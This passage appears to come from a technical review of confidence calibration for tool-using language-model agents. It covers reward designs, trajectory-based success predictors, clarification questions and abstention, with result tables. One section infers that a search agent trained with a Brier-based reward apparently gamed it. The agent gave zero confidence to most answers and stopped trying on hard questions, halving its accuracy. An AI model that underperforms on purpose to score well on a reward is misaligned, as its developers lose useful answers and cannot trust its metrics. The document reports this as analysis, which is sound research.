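With equal weights $\beta$, the formula simplifies to $(1+\beta)h-\beta(q-h)^2$. Dividing by $1+\beta$ gives the Brier-based reward with $\lambda=\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is always below 1. For example, $\beta=1/2$ corresponds to $\lambda=1/3$. The margin-separated reward is therefore either a Brier-based reward with a smaller weight or a reward that favours reporting a confidence slightly different from $h$.

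### Results for search agents

Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and let them search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that moves all confidences towards 50%, here by a fixed amount.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
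| Ordinary reward | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| Ordinary reward, then temperature scaling | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.600 |
| Brier-based, weight 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier-based, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The margin-separated reward improved calibration and ranking without lowering accuracy, and the other two models also improved on both measures. Temperature scaling can't change the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order. Since the ranking improved here, the agent must have learned something about which of its answers were wrong.

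A weight of 1 gave by far the best ECE, but accuracy fell by about half. The drop is consistent with the weak incentive on hard questions. It isn't inevitable, since Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on NQ with the same reward. However, its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on a set of short factual questions that wasn't used in training.

In the rows with the new rewards, ECE and the Brier score are almost equal. They would be exactly equal if the agent stated only 0% or 100% confidence, because both would then be the share of answers that were wrong at 100% or right at 0%. The near match doesn't prove that the agent did this, since the two scores are also equal for a group of answers whose stated confidence is exactly twice their accuracy.

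The AUROC provides a further check for the agent trained with a weight of 1. Suppose that every right answer got 100% confidence and every wrong answer got either 0% or 100%. An ECE of 0.091 would then mean that 9.1% of all answers were wrong but got 100%, and these would make up 11.7% of the wrong answers. They tie with the right answers and count half, so the AUROC would be $1-0.117/2=0.941$, the published value. The same calculation gives the published AUROC on the other two question sets.

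This agent therefore probably stated zero confidence for about 69% of its NQ answers, and almost none of those were right. Real guesses would sometimes be right, so the agent had apparently stopped trying on those questions. That would explain why its accuracy halved while its AUROC rose to 0.941.

If the agent with the margin-separated reward also stated only 0% or 100%, its scores imply that it gave 100% to about half of its answers, of which roughly 65% were right, and 0% to the rest, of which roughly 26% were right. In that case, it would have received a higher reward by stating 65% and 26%, so training had not reached the optimum that the formula describes. Its Brier score of 0.303 is also worse than the 0.248 it would get by stating 45.5% every time. The clearest gain is in ranking, and a simple correction fitted to past outcomes could fix much of the remaining calibration error.

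The improvement carried over only partly to live web search. On the short factual questions, ECE fell for all three models, from 0.213 to 0.175 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.204 to 0.176 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.140 to 0.034 for Qwen3-4B. However, AUROC rose only for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.659 to 0.823. It fell from 0.831 to 0.790 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.825 to 0.765 for Qwen3-4B.

Xuan and colleagues trained a separate agent for code with the margin-separated reward. The results therefore show that the reward works with another tool, but they do not show that a search agent's confidence transfers. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 while accuracy stayed at 77%. On the harder AIME problems, ECE remained above 0.5, although AUROC on the 2025 set rose from 0.498 to 0.695. ECE and the Brier score differ clearly in these results, so the agent probably used intermediate confidences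 more often.

Unlike entropy, these rewards depend on whether the answer is right, so training penalizes an agent that trusts a misleading page. The agent can learn how often such pages mislead it on average. To recognize the old census page in the water example, it would also need a visible clue, such as the date, and training questions in which old pages led to wrong answers.

### How training on tool decisions can blur the signal

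Training can also damage a signal that worked before. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents on When2Call, a benchmark where the agent must decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or admit that it can't help.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's right decisions had lower perplexity than its wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between the two distributions by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Training that rewarded right decisions raised this overlap from 34.5% to 70.2%, as the agent became more certain of both its right and wrong decisions. (The paper's introduction describes these figures as the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty, but the paper's formula is for the overlap.)

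Their remedy adds a coefficient to the reward. For each request, the method subtracts the average perplexity of the right decisions from that of the wrong ones. If $m$ is this gap, it multiplies the reward for choosing the right kind of action by

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/0.1}}.$$

The coefficient $c$ is 0.5 when there is no gap and approaches 1 as the gap grows. A right choice earns 2 points more than a clearly wrong one at $c=1$, and 1 point more at $c=0.5$.

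| Qwen3-4B | Overlap | When2Call accuracy | BFCL, overall | BFCL, multi-turn | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.5% | 69.4% | 38.6 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Trained without the coefficient | 70.2% | 72.5% | 39.0 | 22.8 | 39.4 |
| Trained with the coefficient | 35.3% | 80.8% | 48.0 | 49.6 | 56.4 |

ToolSandbox tests agents in simulated conversations where they use tools to change things such as contacts and settings. Without the coefficient, training slightly improved the decisions it targeted but badly hurt performance on longer tasks. With the coefficient, the agent kept roughly its original separation and made better decisions, although its multi-turn score on BFCL was still a little lower than before training.

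Part of the overall gain on BFCL may have little to do with uncertainty. The model scored 38 on one group of mostly single-turn requests before training and 89 after. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 88 on that group, so the smaller model probably had trouble with the answer format before training.

In the published ToolSandbox table, the figures for a rival method on an 8-billion-parameter model are exactly 6.00 points below those for a 235-billion-parameter model in 14 of 16 columns. Real measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the comparisons with rival methods deserve some caution.

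The coefficient is the same for every decision sampled for one request. It gives more weight to choosing the right action on requests where a gap already exists, but doesn't directly reward an agent for being less certain of a wrong decision. The experiments showed that the separation was restored, which the formula alone didn't guarantee.

### Predicting success from the record of a run

A separate program can estimate an agent's chance of success without changing the agent. Early work of this kind focused on tool calls. *SMARTCAL* (2024) found that models often misused tools and were overconfident in choosing them, regardless of their general ability. Its correction lowered ECE by 21.6% compared with existing methods and raised question-answering performance by 8.6%. ProbeCal (2024) recalibrates the token probabilities of a tool-using agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification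 Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) groups ProbeCal with methods that need graded examples and access to the model's probabilities.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, extended the idea to whole runs. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), turns the token probabilities of a run into 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, and others how much it varies within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of these numbers, the predicted chance of success is

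$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}.$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from graded runs. A second version sets many of the weights to zero, which leaves fewer numbers to fit.

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks with 165 to 500 runs each, using agents that write Python code and can search the web. The table lists ECE and then AUROC for SimpleQA (simple factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam.

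| Signal | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC, all features | 0.075 / 0.727 | 0.124 / 0.704 | 0.072 / 0.617 |
| HTC, selected features | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

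The gains in AUROC are moderate. The fall in ECE on the exam is large, but temperature scaling is a weak baseline there because few of the runs succeeded and it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. A predictor that always output the average success rate would also have an ECE close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the record of a whole run can never be less informative than its last step. This is true for an ideal predictor, but a real one must learn its weights from a few hundred runs. The version of HTC with fewer features did better on all three benchmarks in the table. HTC also had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on SimpleQA runs.

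The most useful feature usually came from the first or last step, which agrees with the results for stated confidence in long web searches. The predictive features on SimpleQA came from several groups, while those on GPQA came mostly from the start and end of the run.

A predictor trained on one task sometimes works on another. The predictor trained on SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.732 against 0.729. On GPQA, its AUROC was 0.629, against 0.706 for one trained on GPQA, and its ECE was three times as high.

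A predictor's ranking can transfer to new tasks even when its calibration doesn't. A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.645 on Humanity's Last Exam, the same as one trained directly on that exam, but its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the directly trained one. Its predictions probably reflected the much higher success rate on the easier test. A developer who moves a predictor to new tasks would therefore need some graded runs from those tasks, at least to correct its average prediction.

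The hardest test of transfer used GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that often require planning and several tools. Zhang and colleagues trained one predictor on the other seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA unchanged. It was better calibrated than a predictor trained on GAIA (ECE 0.118 against 0.142) but worse at separating successful runs from failed ones (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every run a 50% chance of success, so although it was reasonably calibrated, it provided little information about individual runs.

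HTC doesn't read the tool results. It learns from final outcomes, so it can account for how often those results are wrong on average. But a wrong result that leaves the token probabilities unchanged doesn't affect the score.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, would let the tool's response affect the score. Before a tool call, the method uses the model's token probabilities to predict whether the result will be a success, a partial result, an error or empty. The confidence at step $t$ is

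$$c_t=\delta\,c_t^{\text{raw}}+(1-\delta)\,c_{t-1}\,\gamma_{t-1},$$

where $c_t^{\text{raw}}$ comes from the agent's reasoning at that step, $\delta$ is a fixed weight, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is a discount for surprise at the previous result. Since only one kind of result actually occurs, the discount equals the probability that the agent had given to it.

For example, suppose $\delta=0.4$, the raw confidence is 0.8 and the previous confidence is 0.9. If the agent gave success a probability of 0.9 and the call succeeds, the new confidence is 0.81. If the call instead returns an error that the agent gave a probability of 0.05, the new confidence is 0.35. Retrieving the old census page would count as a success, so the agent would keep its high confidence.

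Mao also plans to label each step by type, such as retrieval or calculation, and to look for patterns that precede failure, for instance a drop in confidence whenever the agent moves from retrieval to writing its answer. This might help where an average hides which type of step caused the doubt. The results so far cover reasoning without tools, and the tests on tool-using agents are still to come.

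### Asking the user

A signal that predicts failure doesn't show what to do about it. Lin and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask whether acting differently now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage. For example, if an agent is likely to fail because the user forgot to give a date, asking the user one question may be enough, but asking won't help if the database lacks the figure the agent needs.

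*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, an agent that looks for missing arguments before it calls a tool. A language model proposes possible calls and marks the arguments it doesn't know. SAGE then measures uncertainty by counting how many values the tool's definition allows for each unknown argument, instead of using the model's token probabilities or repeated answers.

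Suppose a user asks for a flight but leaves out the date and the cabin class, and the tool allows four dates and two classes. There are eight possible calls, and SAGE treats them as equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/8. It values a question $k$ by how much the answer $r$ is expected to raise the probability of the best call:

$$V(k)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_i\pi_i^{(k,r)}\Big]-\max_i\pi_i.$$

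Here $\pi_i$ is the current probability of call $i$, and $\pi_i^{(k,r)}$ is its probability after the answer. Asking for the date leaves two possible calls and raises the best probability to 1/2, a gain of 3/8. Asking for the class leaves four and gains only 1/8, so SAGE asks for the date first. It subtracts a penalty for returning to an argument already asked about, and stops when the value of the best remaining question is too small relative to the probability of the best call.

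This calculation avoids needless questions. If a user wants to call "Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex. But the calculation relies on the language model to identify which arguments are missing. It treats any argument the model fills in as certain, even if the model invented it, and Suri and colleagues note that models often invent missing arguments. It also treats the possible values of a missing argument as equally likely, even though most users might want economy class, for example.

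Suri and colleagues tested SAGE with a simulated user on 716 requests involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, it covered 7% to 39% more of the task than other methods while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The benchmark compares the agent's calls with reference calls, so this result reflects better actions, not only better prediction of failure. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with the same uncertainty measure as a reward raised its accuracy on When2Call from 36.5% to 65.2%.

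SAGE gave more mixed results when Zhou and colleagues tested it as a rival method. It raised When2Call accuracy from 69.4% to 73.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 45.2% to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B. But it lowered scores on multi-turn BFCL tasks from 52.0 to 41.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 37.8 to 36.4 for Qwen3-8B, and it barely changed ToolSandbox scores. Better decisions about when to ask don't necessarily lead to more completed tasks, especially if most tasks don't require a question.

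Matsnev takes a simpler approach and prompts the agent for two numbers, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about what the user wants. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the user a question. The two are kept separate because low confidence in an action may only mean that many products look alike, while a request for "a shirt" with no size or colour needs clarification.

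To test this, Matsnev removed necessary details from half of the tasks in an online shop and in the household simulation ALFWorld. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked. Averaged over five models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a single score that the agent could also see at later steps. These are relative gains, and an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67. F1 doesn't measure whether the agent then completed the task.

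Related work combines signals or trains agents to ask clarifying questions. *CLAIM* (2026) found that neither entropy nor a language model's judgment was enough by itself to decide when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal, so a polite but uninformative question gets no reward. None of these methods would help with the water question, because the user has already named the town and the year.

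### Reconsidering or declining to answer

An agent can also react to low confidence by reconsidering its plan. One method keeps the agent's stated confidence in its memory and makes it reflect whenever that confidence is low. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this lowered When2Call accuracy from 69.4% to 56.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 45.2% to 34.3% for Qwen3-8B. BFCL scores also fell, from 38.6 to 35.2 for Qwen3-4B and from 41.6 to 29.1 for Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-4B gained 2.6 points on ToolSandbox. These results need some caution because they come from a rival group's implementation of the method, but they suggest that acting on an unreliable signal can be worse than ignoring it.

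Declining to answer is safer, but how much it helps depends on how often the agent would have been right and how harmful a mistake would be. On easier questions, for instance, R2C improved decisions about when to withhold an answer, but on the hardest ones it did barely better than never answering.

We can roughly compare the search agents that Xuan and colleagues trained if the inference that they stated only 0% or 100% confidence is correct. The comparison assumes that the agents with the new rewards answer only at 100% confidence, while the ordinary agent answers every question. A right answer earns 1 point, and a withheld answer earns nothing. The table shows the results per 100 NQ questions for Qwen2.5-3B.

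| Training | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 43 | 57 | −14 | −71 |
| Margin-separated | 33 | 18 | +15 | −2 |
| Brier-based, weight 1 | 22 | 9 | +13 | +4 |

If a wrong answer counts as much against an agent as a right answer counts for it, the two new rewards are about equally good, and both are far better than answering every question. If a wrong answer counts twice as much, the agent whose accuracy fell by half does best, and it is the only one of the three that does better than never answering.
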